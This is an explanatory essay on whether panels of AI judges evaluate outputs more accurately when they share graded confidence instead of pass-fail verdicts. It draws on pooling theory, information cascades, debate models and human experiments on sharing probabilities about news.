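# Whether AI judges evaluate more accurately when they share graded confidence instead of pass-fail verdicts

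## AI judges, pass-fail verdicts and graded confidence

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates an output, usually text written by another language model. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Evaluators use AI judges because many tasks, such as summarising a report or answering a question in a few paragraphs, have many acceptable answers, so a simple program can't check responses against a key. People can grade these responses, but this is slow and expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, lists costly human grading as one of the bottlenecks in testing language models on open-ended tasks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for independent testers from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that automated grading offers scale and consistency. It also tells evaluators to check their judges against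 human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests that they consider using more than one judge.

In the review *When AIs Judge AIs*, Yu (2025) distinguishes judges that assess one output at a time, judges that compare two outputs and pick the better one, and judges that work through a checklist of criteria. The simplest task is to decide whether a single answer contains a factual error.

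*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of factuality tests from Google that relies on AI judges. One item shows a photograph of a railway engine and asks what it is and when it was introduced. Human annotators had listed the facts a good answer needs, including that this is engine 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway and that it was introduced in 1949. The model under test replied that the engine's design dated from 1939 and this particular engine from 1945. An AI judge compared the reply with the listed facts and labeled it a clear contradiction. A careful human grader might have hesitated, since a design, a single engine and its service with one railway can each have a different starting year. The judge had only two labels to choose from, so it could not record any uncertainty.

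In another part of the suite, the judge reads a document, a request and a response. It marks the response accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

### Why evaluators use panels

A panel is a group of AI judges whose assessments of the same output an evaluator combines. Evaluators use panels partly because individual judges are biased. Yu reports that judges tend to favour long answers and answers in a style close to their own, which is a problem when a judge has to grade the model it is built on. The original version of the document test, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), therefore used three judges from three companies. Cheng and colleagues replaced them with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and GPT-5 from OpenAI. In both versions, each judge works alone, and the benchmark averages the percentages of responses that the judges marked accurate.

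A majority of a panel is right more often than a typical member if each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently. This advantage grows with the size of the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this reasoning to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 and disputes the assumption of independence, because AI judges make many of their mistakes on the same items (correlated errors).

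Panels of AI judges do not always outperform their individual members. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compared three judges with their own majority vote at spotting unsupported statements. The vote could improve on the single judges, but o3-mini-high alone did better on one question-answering dataset. Cheng and colleagues tried a mixed panel of three models for a test of short factual answers, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone produced the same rankings, and kept the single judge for simplicity.

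### Why a 4 out of 5 is not 80% confidence

The judge in the railway example gave a verdict, which is a two-way assessment, such as pass or fail, with no statement of certainty. Graded confidence is a probability, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. It can refer to the output (a 20% chance that this answer is correct) or to the judge's own verdict (fail, with 80% confidence), and on a two-way question the two are equivalent. A quality score rates how good an output is, for example from 1 to 5.

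A judge can reasonably rate an answer 4 out of 5 and still be almost certain that it contains an error, so the rating doesn't necessarily mean 80% confidence that the answer is correct. Suppose the answer makes ten claims, nine of them right and one plainly wrong. Under a rule that fails an answer for one wrong claim, the chance that this answer is correct is close to zero.

Rescaling a judge's ratings does not show how likely an answer is to be correct. *UQLM* (2025), a software package that can run panels of judges, converts the five ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a 4 becomes 0.75, whereas dividing by five gives 0.8. Neither figure is based on how often answers rated 4 turn out to be correct. A 4 also varies in meaning from judge to judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two judges using a five-point scale. One uses all five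 ratings, while the other gives only 3, 4 or 5, which makes 4 its middle rating.

However, a rating can have its own confidence. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) studies judges that assess answers about images. It looks at the probability the model assigned to each possible rating and treats a concentrated distribution as high confidence. Two judges might both report a 4, even though one gave that rating a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.3, with the rest spread over 2, 3 and 5.

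Evaluators can get graded confidence by asking an AI judge for it. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had judges answer true or false and then state a confidence from 0 to 100. Evaluators can also compute confidence, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used the probabilities of the possible verdicts. Access to these probabilities is becoming rarer. According to Hsiao, Anthropic never provided it for its Claude models, and Google withdrew it from Gemini with version 3.1 Pro.

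### Three judges who disagree

Suppose three judges put the chance that an answer is correct at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If each judge passes any answer it rates above 0.5, one passes this answer and two fail it, so the majority verdict is fail. Averaging the three probabilities instead gives about 0.57, which is a pass by the same threshold.

The example does not show which result is right. The average may have accepted a correct answer because the judge at 0.9 picked up a fact that the other two missed, or a wrong answer because that judge gives 0.9 to nearly everything.

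Panels with quite different levels of confidence can produce the same two-to-one vote. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 fail an answer by two votes to one, as do 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, but the first set averages 0.37 and the second 0.57, so averaging fails the answer only in the first case. Ba and colleagues used this kind of information to estimate when a majority vote is likely to be wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, the majority of 17 judges picked the wrong answer on 34% of items. The researchers gave each item a risk score based on the judges' probabilities, and the error rate was just under 20% in the half of the items with the lowest scores. The score also used how far judgements shift when the judging conditions change, for example when the two answers swap places, so the result cannot be credited to graded confidence alone.

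### Format and contact

The question of whether AI judges do better when they share graded confidence combines two separate choices. Judges can give pass-fail verdicts or graded confidence, and their assessments can be pooled or exchanged. In pooling, an evaluator combines the assessments by a rule, such as a vote or an average, and no judge sees another's. In exchange, judges see one another's assessments and can revise their own before the final result. These choices give four designs, which the table applies to the judges with confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4.

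| | Verdicts | Graded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooling** | Judges work alone; the vote is two to one for fail | Judges work alone; the average is 0.57, a pass |
| **Exchange** | Each judge sees one pass and two fails and may revise; then a vote | Each judge sees 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and may revise; then an average |

Graded confidence shows that the two fails were close to 50-50 and that the pass was firm, which pass-fail verdicts leave out. When judges share this information, the outcome depends on how they respond to it.

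Answering the question requires comparing judges that share pass-fail verdicts with judges that share probabilities. If an experimenter instead compares a plain majority vote with a panel that exchanges probabilities, and the panel is more accurate, the gain could come from the format, from the contact between judges, or from the opportunity to answer twice. Comparing votes with averages among judges that never communicate isolates the format but doesn't test sharing. Even when both groups share their judgments, a vote and an average combine the final answers differently, which could affect accuracy regardless of what the judges saw beforehand. A better experiment would collect a private probability from every judge at the end, combine those probabilities in the same way throughout, and vary only what the judges see of one another's judgments.

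Much of the work on contact between AI judges uses deliberation, in which judges exchange arguments as well as assessments. In ChatEval, one of the systems in Yu's review, judges with different assigned roles discuss the strengths and weaknesses of a response before they settle on a rating. In multi-agent debate, a related procedure, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. An argument can change a judge's assessment whatever confidence score accompanies it, so an improvement from deliberation is not by itself evidence for graded confidence. Hsiao's prompts include a "self-debate", but this involves no exchange between judges, since a single judge argues for true, then for false, and then decides.

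### Calibration and discrimination

Graded confidence is worth sharing only if it adds information to the verdict. Researchers assess it on two properties, and a judge's confidence can have one without the other.

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated judge states 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. In the notation of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), perfect calibration means that Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts judgements into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgements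 in its bin.

Discrimination is the extent to which a judge is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

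Suppose a judge passes 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are correct. The judge is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero, because it is right 90% of the time. But its confidence is useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, because every answer gets the same number, so its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, does reflect this weakness. Lower is better, and this judge scores 0.09, while a judge that gave 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one would score 0.

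Even when its confidence is well calibrated, a model that discriminates poorly between correct and wrong answers may have to withhold many correct ones to reduce its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

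Pass-fail verdicts can hide the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges against human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were accurate. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human ratings about 79% of the time but caught none of the inaccurate responses. GPT-5, with the prompt the researchers adopted, agreed only 72% of the time, but its precision and recall imply that it caught about two thirds of the inaccurate responses. The researchers chose their judges by a measure that gives the accurate and inaccurate classes equal weight.

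Suppose three judges on a panel all attach the same 90% confidence to every verdict, whether pass or fail. A pass then counts as a probability of 0.9 and a fail as 0.1, so the average is above 0.5 exactly when at least two judges pass the answer, which is the same result as a majority vote. Judges that exchange these numbers also get no more information than the verdicts alone would give them. Some AI judges come close to this. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a passage is relevant to a search, and measured their confidence by the probabilities behind their answers. With two labels available, every model averaged more than 95% confidence on both its wrong and its right judgements.

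In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021) found that groups of people who exchanged probabilities judged news more accurately, and with less partisan division, than groups who exchanged true-or-false answers. They attribute the benefit to people's ability to signal doubt, but the benefit might not carry over to AI judges whose confidence hardly varies or that make the same mistakes as each other.

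## What theory says about sharing probabilities instead of verdicts

A judge that turns its probability into a pass-fail verdict reports only whether the probability was above or below 0.5. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a pass, so anyone who sees only the pass has to guess how much weight to give it.

Odds make it easier to calculate what judges lose by sharing only verdicts. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.9 means odds of 9 and 0.4 means odds of 2/3. The three judges in the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If each judge is well calibrated and has independent evidence, and the answer was as likely to be correct as not before anyone looked at it, their odds multiply under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence: 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, or a probability of 0.8. This is called log-odds pooling because adding the logarithms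 of the odds gives the same result.

Someone who sees only the verdicts reaches a very different conclusion from the same judges and evidence. If each judge's verdicts are right 70% of the time, one pass and two fails give odds of 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/7, or a probability of 0.3.

This result depends heavily on the even starting odds. If 80% of answers are correct and the judges start from that rate, a judge at 0.4 has moved down from 0.8, which implies strong evidence against this answer. The judge at 0.9 has found only mild evidence in favour. Counting the shared starting point once instead of three times lowers the pooled probability to 0.2.

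Log-odds pooling gives 0.8 in the original example, while a plain average gives 0.57. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues explain when each rule is appropriate in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (2025). Adding log-odds is right when the judges draw on separate evidence, while averaging makes more sense when they draw on the same evidence and differ only through noise. AI judges that read the same answer are probably somewhere between these two cases.

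Stinson and colleagues also tested the rules on people. They had 376 participants each rate the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims without contact with one another. A random individual rating was on the right side of 0.5 about 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the ratings were converted to true-or-false votes and the majority taken, about 75% when the ratings were averaged, and about 77% when their log-odds were averaged. Every method used the same ratings, so the gains were due to the format and the pooling rule. Adding log-odds instead of averaging them produces the same verdicts, but it made the pooled probabilities far too extreme because the participants' evidence overlapped.

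The researchers got a further gain, to about 82%, by using 600 claims with known answers to correct each person's over- or underconfidence. A single correction for the whole group did not help. An evaluator therefore gets more out of graded confidence after correcting each judge's ratings separately.

### When judges speak in turn

Verdicts lose more information when each judge sees earlier verdicts before giving its own. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed people who decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points the right way with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their evidence.

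In a panel with p = 0.7, the first judge follows its own evidence. The second judge gives the same verdict if its evidence agrees, and tosses a coin if its evidence disagrees, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. Suppose both judges pass the answer. A third judge whose own evidence points to a fail should still pass it, because two earlier passes outweigh one piece of contrary evidence. Since the third judge would have passed the answer either way, its verdict gives the fourth judge no new information. The fourth judge is therefore in the same position as the third and also passes the answer, as does every later judge.

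This is an information cascade: judges rationally ignore their own evidence, so it never reaches the rest of the panel. It differs from conformity because every judge is making the best use of what it can see. Cascades start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten judges is below 0.1% for any p. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the eventual cascade is correct with probability p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²), which is about 75% for p = 0.7. Adding more judges doesn't raise that figure. By comparison, nine judges with equally good, independent evidence who vote without seeing one another's verdicts reach the right majority 90% of the time.

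Sharing probabilities can let later judges see what evidence earlier judges found. With the same p, a first judge with favourable evidence reports 0.7, and a second reports 0.84. A third judge with contrary evidence reports 0.7, which is still a pass, but the drop from 0.84 shows that its evidence was contrary. If the next two judges also have contrary evidence, they report 0.5 and 0.3, and the panel's verdict changes from pass to fail. If the judges had shared only verdicts, the third would have reported a pass, and the panel's verdict would never have changed.

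According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), Lee (1993) showed in *On the convergence of informational cascades* that wrong cascades can always arise when people choose among separate options. They do not arise when every small change in belief changes the choice, because later people can then infer each person's evidence from their choice.

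But a slightly finer scale can be worse than pass-fail. In the survey's example, people in turn report one of several evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 and lose the squared distance between their report and the truth, as in the Brier score. With p = 0.7 and only 0 and 1 available, the first person follows the evidence and expects to lose 0.3. If 0.5 is also available, reporting it loses exactly 0.25, so the first person chooses 0.5 whatever the evidence. Others learn nothing from that report, so they all choose 0.5 too. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the group's final choice rises from about 0.39 with two levels to 0.5 with three, but falls below 0.2 with five. A panel that can answer "pass", "fail" or "unsure" might therefore share less information than one that must choose pass or fail.

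Sharing weak evidence requires a much finer scale. For p = 0.51, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that 49 levels are no better than three. The closest level above 0.5 is about 0.52, so a person whose belief is 0.51 rounds it down to 0.5, and the evidence is not passed on.

*Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces* (Huck and Oechssler, 1997) shows with a counterexample that even a continuous scale doesn't always prevent cascades. A finer scale helps only if the reported number changes with the evidence. The relevance judges described earlier would gain little from a 101-point scale, because they averaged more than 95% confidence whether they were right or wrong.

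### What exchange adds to pooling

An evaluator can prevent these cascades by collecting every judge's assessment privately before sharing any of them. But if the assessments are probabilities, the evaluator can pool them without sharing them, so it is less obvious why the judges should see each other's.

Under the assumptions that gave 0.8 for the three judges, having them exchange probabilities adds nothing. Each judge would multiply the same odds and arrive at 0.8, which the evaluator could have calculated directly. A second round could make the result worse. If the judges treated the three reports of 0.8 as new, independent evidence, they would count everything three times and get odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or a probability of 0.98.

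Real judges might not follow Bayes' rule. In a simpler model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's estimates. The table shows one round in which each of the three judges moves some fraction of the way from its own probability to the group's mean, which starts at 0.57.

| How far the judges move | New probabilities | New mean |
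|---|---|---|
| All move 50% of the way | 0.73, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.57 |
| The judge at 0.9 moves 10%, the others 60% | 0.87, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The judge at 0.9 moves 60%, the others 10% | 0.70, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.51 |

When all the judges move the same fraction of the way towards the panel's mean, the mean does not change. Otherwise it shifts towards the judges that move less. The change is exactly minus the covariance between the judges' probabilities and the fractions they move. A rise in the mean to 0.62 is an improvement if the answer is correct, because the judge at 0.9 was then the most accurate, but it makes the panel less accurate if the answer is wrong. So sharing probabilities helps when the more accurate judges move less.

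An evaluator who knew which judge to trust could get 0.62 without any communication between the judges, by giving the judge at 0.9 a weight of 44% and the others 28% each. Exchanging estimates is useful only if the judges can tell which of them should keep its estimate for this particular answer. That's plausible in some cases, such as when one judge has checked a date against the source document, which gives it a reason to keep its estimate that its average accuracy wouldn't show.

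Exchanging probabilities can also change the vote without changing the mean. After one round in which each judge moves halfway to the mean, two of the three are still below 0.5, so the vote is still to fail the answer. After a second round the probabilities are 0.65, 0.525 and 0.525, and all three judges pass it. An experiment that counted votes at the end would record a large effect of exchange, although averaging the private probabilities at the start would have given the same verdict.

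### Why plain debate leaves the average belief unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved a similar result for multi-agent debate. They assume that each language model keeps a count for each possible answer and picks an answer at random in proportion to these counts. It then sees the other models' answers and, for each one, adds one to that answer's count.

Debate among models works like a Pólya urn, a standard example in probability. Suppose an urn holds three balls for the right answer and seven for wrong ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. The share of right balls rises to 4/11 with probability 0.3 and falls to 3/11 with probability 0.7, so the expected share is still 0.3. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. Any one debate may raise or lower the models' belief in the right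 answer, but on average that belief does not change.

The theorem applies only when each model's belief equals the average belief of the models whose answers it sees. Identical copies of a model meet this condition if they all see one another's answers. When different models debate, individual beliefs can drift, but Choi and colleagues show that a group-level measure of belief is still a martingale.

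Debate can make a panel's majority vote less accurate even when it leaves the models' average belief unchanged. If five models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they debate until they all agree, and their average belief stays at 70%, the panel is right only 70% of the time because the models' errors are no longer independent.

The experiments by Choi and colleagues mostly fit the theory. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven benchmarks. On average, a vote taken before any debate was right 77% of the time, and a single copy 72%. The vote's accuracy fell to 74% after two rounds in which every copy saw all the answers, and to about 71% after five. The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat. On arithmetic problems, though, the vote fell from 99% to 67% after five rounds, below the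 81% a single copy scored. Debate seems to have made the models worse on that task, which the theory does not predict.

For debate to become more accurate, something has to favour the right answers. The researchers tried an ideal version, in which any copy that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Accuracy after five rounds rose to 83%, but this method requires already knowing the right answers. They then used the majority answer in place of the right one, so a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. This raised accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 75%, still below the 77% from voting without debate.

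### When confidence can tip the balance

Sharing confidence could move the models toward the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, makes one change to the urn model. Each answer adds weight in proportion to its stated confidence instead of adding one count. They prove that, for identical models that all see one another's answers, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round if confidence correlates with correctness.

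The exact condition is that E[w × (1 if right, 0 if wrong)] / E[w] is at least p, and sometimes greater, where w is a model's confidence and p is its chance of giving the right answer. This means the share of total confidence placed on right answers must be at least as large as the share of answers that are right.

The published proof has a gap. It replaces the expected value of a ratio (confidence on right answers divided by total confidence) with the ratio of the two expected values. These can differ because a very confident answer also increases the total, so it moves a belief by less than its weight would suggest.

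The conclusion can fail even when the condition holds, because a modest difference in average confidence is not always enough. In one example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, with a total weight of 1 behind its beliefs, and hears one further answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Right answers carry a confidence of 1 half of the time and 0.02 the other half, for an average of 0.51, while wrong answers always carry 0.45. The expected belief in the right answer still falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.487. The conclusion does hold under a stronger condition, that right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence.

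The more serious limit is that the theorem applies to one question at a time. Say 30% of the models' answers to a question are right, and confidence runs from 0 to 10. If right answers have a confidence of 9 and wrong ones 6, right answers get 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.2), or 39%, of the total weight. Swapping the two confidences lowers the right answers' share to 22%.

Neither result is enough for the right answer to win a vote weighted by confidence. Repeated exchange could change that, because it amplifies whatever the confidence favours. If the models chose new answers in proportion to the weights and kept the same pattern of confidence, the share of right answers would rise from 30% to 39%, 49% and then 59%, and the right answer would win after three rounds. The change is slower in the urn model, because earlier beliefs keep some of their weight. If the pattern of confidence were reversed, the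 share of right answers would fall from 30% to 22%, 16% and then 11%.

A panel can satisfy the condition on average and still fail it on many questions. Imagine 100 questions like this one, with the helpful pattern on 80 of them and the reversed pattern on 20. Across all 100, confidence averages 8.4 for right answers and 6.6 for wrong ones, so a researcher measuring discrimination would find confidence informative. But on the 20 reversed questions, sharing confidence moves the models away from the right answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that poor confidence estimates could make their method less effective. On questions where the models are confidently wrong, the method could be worse than leaving confidence out.

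A sample debate in their paper shows that confidence may have little to do with a good outcome. Five models had to name the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon, which is third quarter. Two answered waning crescent, with confidences of 2 and 3 out of 10, and two answered full moon, both with 3. Only one gave the right answer, with a confidence of 2. Right answers therefore made up 20% of the answers but only 15% of the confidence, so the condition failed. Even so, one of the models that had answered full moon switched to third quarter, explaining that the lone dissenter's reasoning was stronger. The benchmark gains that Zhu and colleagues report after training models to state and use confidence also come from debates with written reasoning, so confidence may not account for all of the improvement.

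### The case for verdicts

All of this assumes that a judge's number reflects its evidence, but sometimes a judge malfunctions. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) lists several ways this happens. For example, a judge may write a reply that the software cannot read and records as zero, or it may give nearly everything top marks. Across the paper's 13 open-weight judges, unreadable replies accounted for 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed a third of the time.

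A majority vote limits how much one faulty judge can change the result. If two judges give an answer a probability of 0.4 and a faulty third reports 1 for everything, the answer still fails by two votes to one, but the average probability is 0.6, a pass. Log-odds pooling is even more fragile, because a probability of 1 means infinite odds and overrides any number of other judges. Even if the evaluator caps reports at 0.999, the faulty judge brings the pooled probability above 0.9 when two other judges report 0.1.

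A faulty judge can also sway a majority vote. If two sound judges are each right 80% of the time, independently, they disagree on 32% of answers, and a third judge that passes every answer decides all of those cases. But it can't overturn the other two when they agree.

Acharya and colleagues analyse panels of judges whose quality scores are averaged. In their model, a judge normally reports the true score plus unbiased noise, but sometimes reports an arbitrary one. They prove that the average can then be wrong by any amount, however large the panel. This result depends on faulty scores having no upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, one faulty judge in a panel of ten can shift the average by at most 0.1. Log-odds have no upper or lower bound, so their average can still be wrong by any amount.

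Their alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. A judge whose score is far from the others influences it no more than one whose score is nearby, and it stays within bounds if fewer than half of the judges are faulty. The researchers tested it on panels of three by replacing some of the scores with artificial errors. With 30% of scores replaced by random extremes, the geometric median's typical error on one panel was 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with about 1.45 for the average. The largest differences, up to 540-fold, came from faulty scores far outside the scale, which a simple range check would have caught.

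Using the geometric median to protect against gross errors increased the typical error by at most 6.4% when no errors were added. When the researchers added unbiased noise instead of gross errors, the average did slightly better, as theory predicts. An evaluator choosing between the two methods therefore needs to know whether the judges are just imprecise or sometimes badly wrong in one direction.

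When each judge gives a single probability, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 0.4 for the judges at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. With an odd number of judges, the median is above 0.5 exactly when most of the probabilities are. The robust rule therefore always returns the same verdict as a majority vote, and it discards the information that made graded confidence attractive.

Exchanging probabilities can undo this protection. Acharya and colleagues assume that judges work alone and leave open what happens when judges influence one another. In DeGroot's model, the mean shifts towards judges that hold firm, so a faulty judge that always reports 1 is dangerous. If two sound judges start at 0.2 and move halfway to the mean each round, they reach 0.33, 0.44 and then 0.54. All three judges now pass an answer that the sound ones had thought was probably wrong, and neither a median nor a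 vote can recover the original judgement. If the judges had shared only verdicts, each sound judge would have seen two fails and one pass, and would have stayed at fail by following the majority. An evaluator who wants judges to exchange probabilities can reduce this risk by showing them the panel's median, 0.2 in this case, instead of the individual numbers.

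## Experiments with people who share probabilities or true-false answers

In late 2018, Guilbeault and colleagues compared the two formats in their experiment on news. They recruited 900 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in 45 groups of 20. In 15 groups, people answered yes or no when asked whether a message's content was true. In the other 30, they gave the likelihood that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned people to a format at random and registered the experiment in advance.

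Each group judged four items, two true and two false, from a pool of 12 that included social media posts and front-page headlines on subjects such as vaccines and terrorism. The study used rulings by Snopes, a professional fact-checking organisation, to determine which items were true. Everyone judged each item three times and earned money for an accurate final answer. The first answer was private. Before the second and third, people in the verdict groups saw the percentages of their group that had judged the item true and false, while people in the probability groups saw their group's average estimate. Nobody exchanged arguments.

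To score both formats alike, the researchers converted each person's probability into a verdict. An estimate above 50 counted as "true" and one below 50 as "false", while an estimate of exactly 50 always counted as wrong. For groups, they took the majority vote in the verdict format. In the probability format, they averaged the estimates and converted the average by the same rule.

### Gains for individuals and groups

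Before anyone saw other people's answers, the probability groups and the true-false groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. By the final round, both individuals in the probability groups and the groups as a whole were more likely to have moved towards the truth (p < 0.001 for each). After the researchers controlled for the news item and for people's education, income and other characteristics, the odds that a person had moved towards the truth were 7.75 times as high in the probability groups as in the true-false groups.

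That figure exaggerates how much more people learned, because improvement is easier to register on a 100-point scale than in a true-false answer. Suppose the beliefs of 20 people all move 5 points closer to the truth, and three of them cross 50. All 20 show an improvement if they report probabilities, but only three do if they report verdicts. People who already have the right verdict can't show any improvement in it. Guilbeault and colleagues regard the small visible changes as part of how sharing probabilities works, since other group members can respond to them. That may be true, and it would be a reason to expect better judgements, but it doesn't demonstrate them.

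A fairer measure is how often people who started with the wrong verdict ended with the right one. The probability groups also did better on this measure, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The evidence was stronger for the corresponding result in whole groups (p < 0.01).

However, the group result compares an average with a vote, and small changes in opinion affect the two differently. If everyone in a probability group moves 4 points toward the right answer, a wrong average of 48 becomes a correct 52. A verdict group with 12 wrong votes out of 20 needs at least three people to change their minds before it has a correct majority. Some of the advantage could therefore come from how the researchers combined the final answers, which they could have checked by also counting votes in the probability groups.

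Both these measures also leave out movement away from the correct answer. If people simply changed their minds more in one format, more of them would go from wrong to right, but more might also go from right to wrong. Guilbeault and colleagues report no matching test for people or groups that started right and ended wrong, so the size of the net gain in accuracy is unclear.

Groups that shared probabilities did better than groups that shared true-false answers on five of the six topics, and equally well on health. On terrorism and domestic news, their advantage was more than 50 percentage points, because no true-false group that started wrong on those topics recovered. But most topics had only one news item, so a large difference on one topic might reflect something peculiar about one headline.

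The researchers deliberately used 15 verdict groups and 30 probability groups. They calculated that these numbers would let them detect similar effects, and their ethics board wanted as few people as possible to see misinformation. The imbalance doesn't favour either format, but it leaves only 60 group judgements in the verdict format, and only those that started wrong could count as recoveries. Guilbeault and colleagues caution that the imbalance may limit how far the result generalises.

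### Both displays were graded

Each person in the verdict groups answered only yes or no, but the group saw a graded signal, such as a display showing that 60% of its members believed a story. The experiment therefore compared percentages based on verdicts with percentages based on probabilities.

The verdict display and the probability display can differ a lot. If all 20 people think a story is 60% likely to be true, the verdict display shows that 100% believe it, while the probability display shows an average of 60%. If 12 people put the chance at 55% and the other eight put it at 10%, the verdict display shows that 60% believe it, while the probability display shows an average of 37%.

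Neither display showed individual answers. A member of a probability group could not tell whether an average of 50 came from 20 unsure people or from ten certain the story was true and ten certain it was false. AI judges that see separate confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 have information that nobody in this experiment had. They can give more weight to the confident judge, which could make the panel more or less accurate.

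People also answered a different question in each format, and being asked for a number might make someone think differently about a headline. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that people may already hold beliefs about news as probabilities, which yes-or-no answers stop them from expressing. They leave this idea for later research.

### The partisan gap in trust

Guilbeault and colleagues measured trust as the share of items a person judged true. Since half the items were true, the correct share was 50%. Republicans started out more trusting than Democrats in both formats, with a median gap of 13.5 percentage points in the verdict groups and 7 points in the probability groups (p < 0.01 for each).

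By the final round, the gap between the parties was 14.2 points in the verdict groups (p < 0.001). In the probability groups, the gap had fallen by 5 points (p = 0.01) and was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.12).

The evidence supports a reduction in polarisation, since the researchers tested the fall itself, but not their claim that polarisation was eliminated. The gap fell by 5 points from 7, which suggests that a small gap remained even though it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers do not report testing whether the gap changed more in one format than in the other. The probability groups also began with a gap about half as large, so they had less to close.

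Some of the reduction would be expected even if people learned nothing about the news, because any two subgroups get closer together when everyone moves towards the same average. Democrats made up 43% of the participants and Republicans 23%, so a typical group had about nine Democrats and five Republicans. Since most of the false stories leaned right, Republicans who moved towards the group's average were likely to become more sceptical of stories that happened to be false. With different stories or a different mix of people, the same movement could have made them less accurate.

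The trust score also depends on how many stories a person believes, regardless of whether those stories are true. Someone who believed both false stories and rejected both true ones would have a perfect score because they believed half the stories.

Two earlier experiments help show whether partisan gaps close only because people move towards the middle. In one, *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018), conservatives and liberals interpreted climate information from NASA. In groups with equal numbers of each, people saw the average answer of the members they were connected to. Both sides became more accurate, and the difference between them disappeared. When the researchers also showed political party logos, people learned less from one another and the division persisted. The logos contained no information about the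 climate, so the effect of a shared number depends partly on what appears beside it.

In the other experiment, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) grouped Democrats only with Democrats and Republicans only with Republicans. Exchanging answers still made them more accurate and brought the two parties closer together, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*. Participants saw only their own party's answers, so mixing with the other party can't explain why the gap narrowed. They had a motive to be accurate, according to the university, but people who want to stir up controversy might behave differently.

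Both experiments support the idea that exchanging numbers can reduce partisan differences. Neither had groups that exchanged verdicts, so only the 2021 experiment compares the two formats.

### Why a group's average can improve

In DeGroot's model, a group's average becomes more accurate when the people closest to the truth change their estimates least. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether people behave this way by asking 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a plate of food (described in Becker, 2018, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*).

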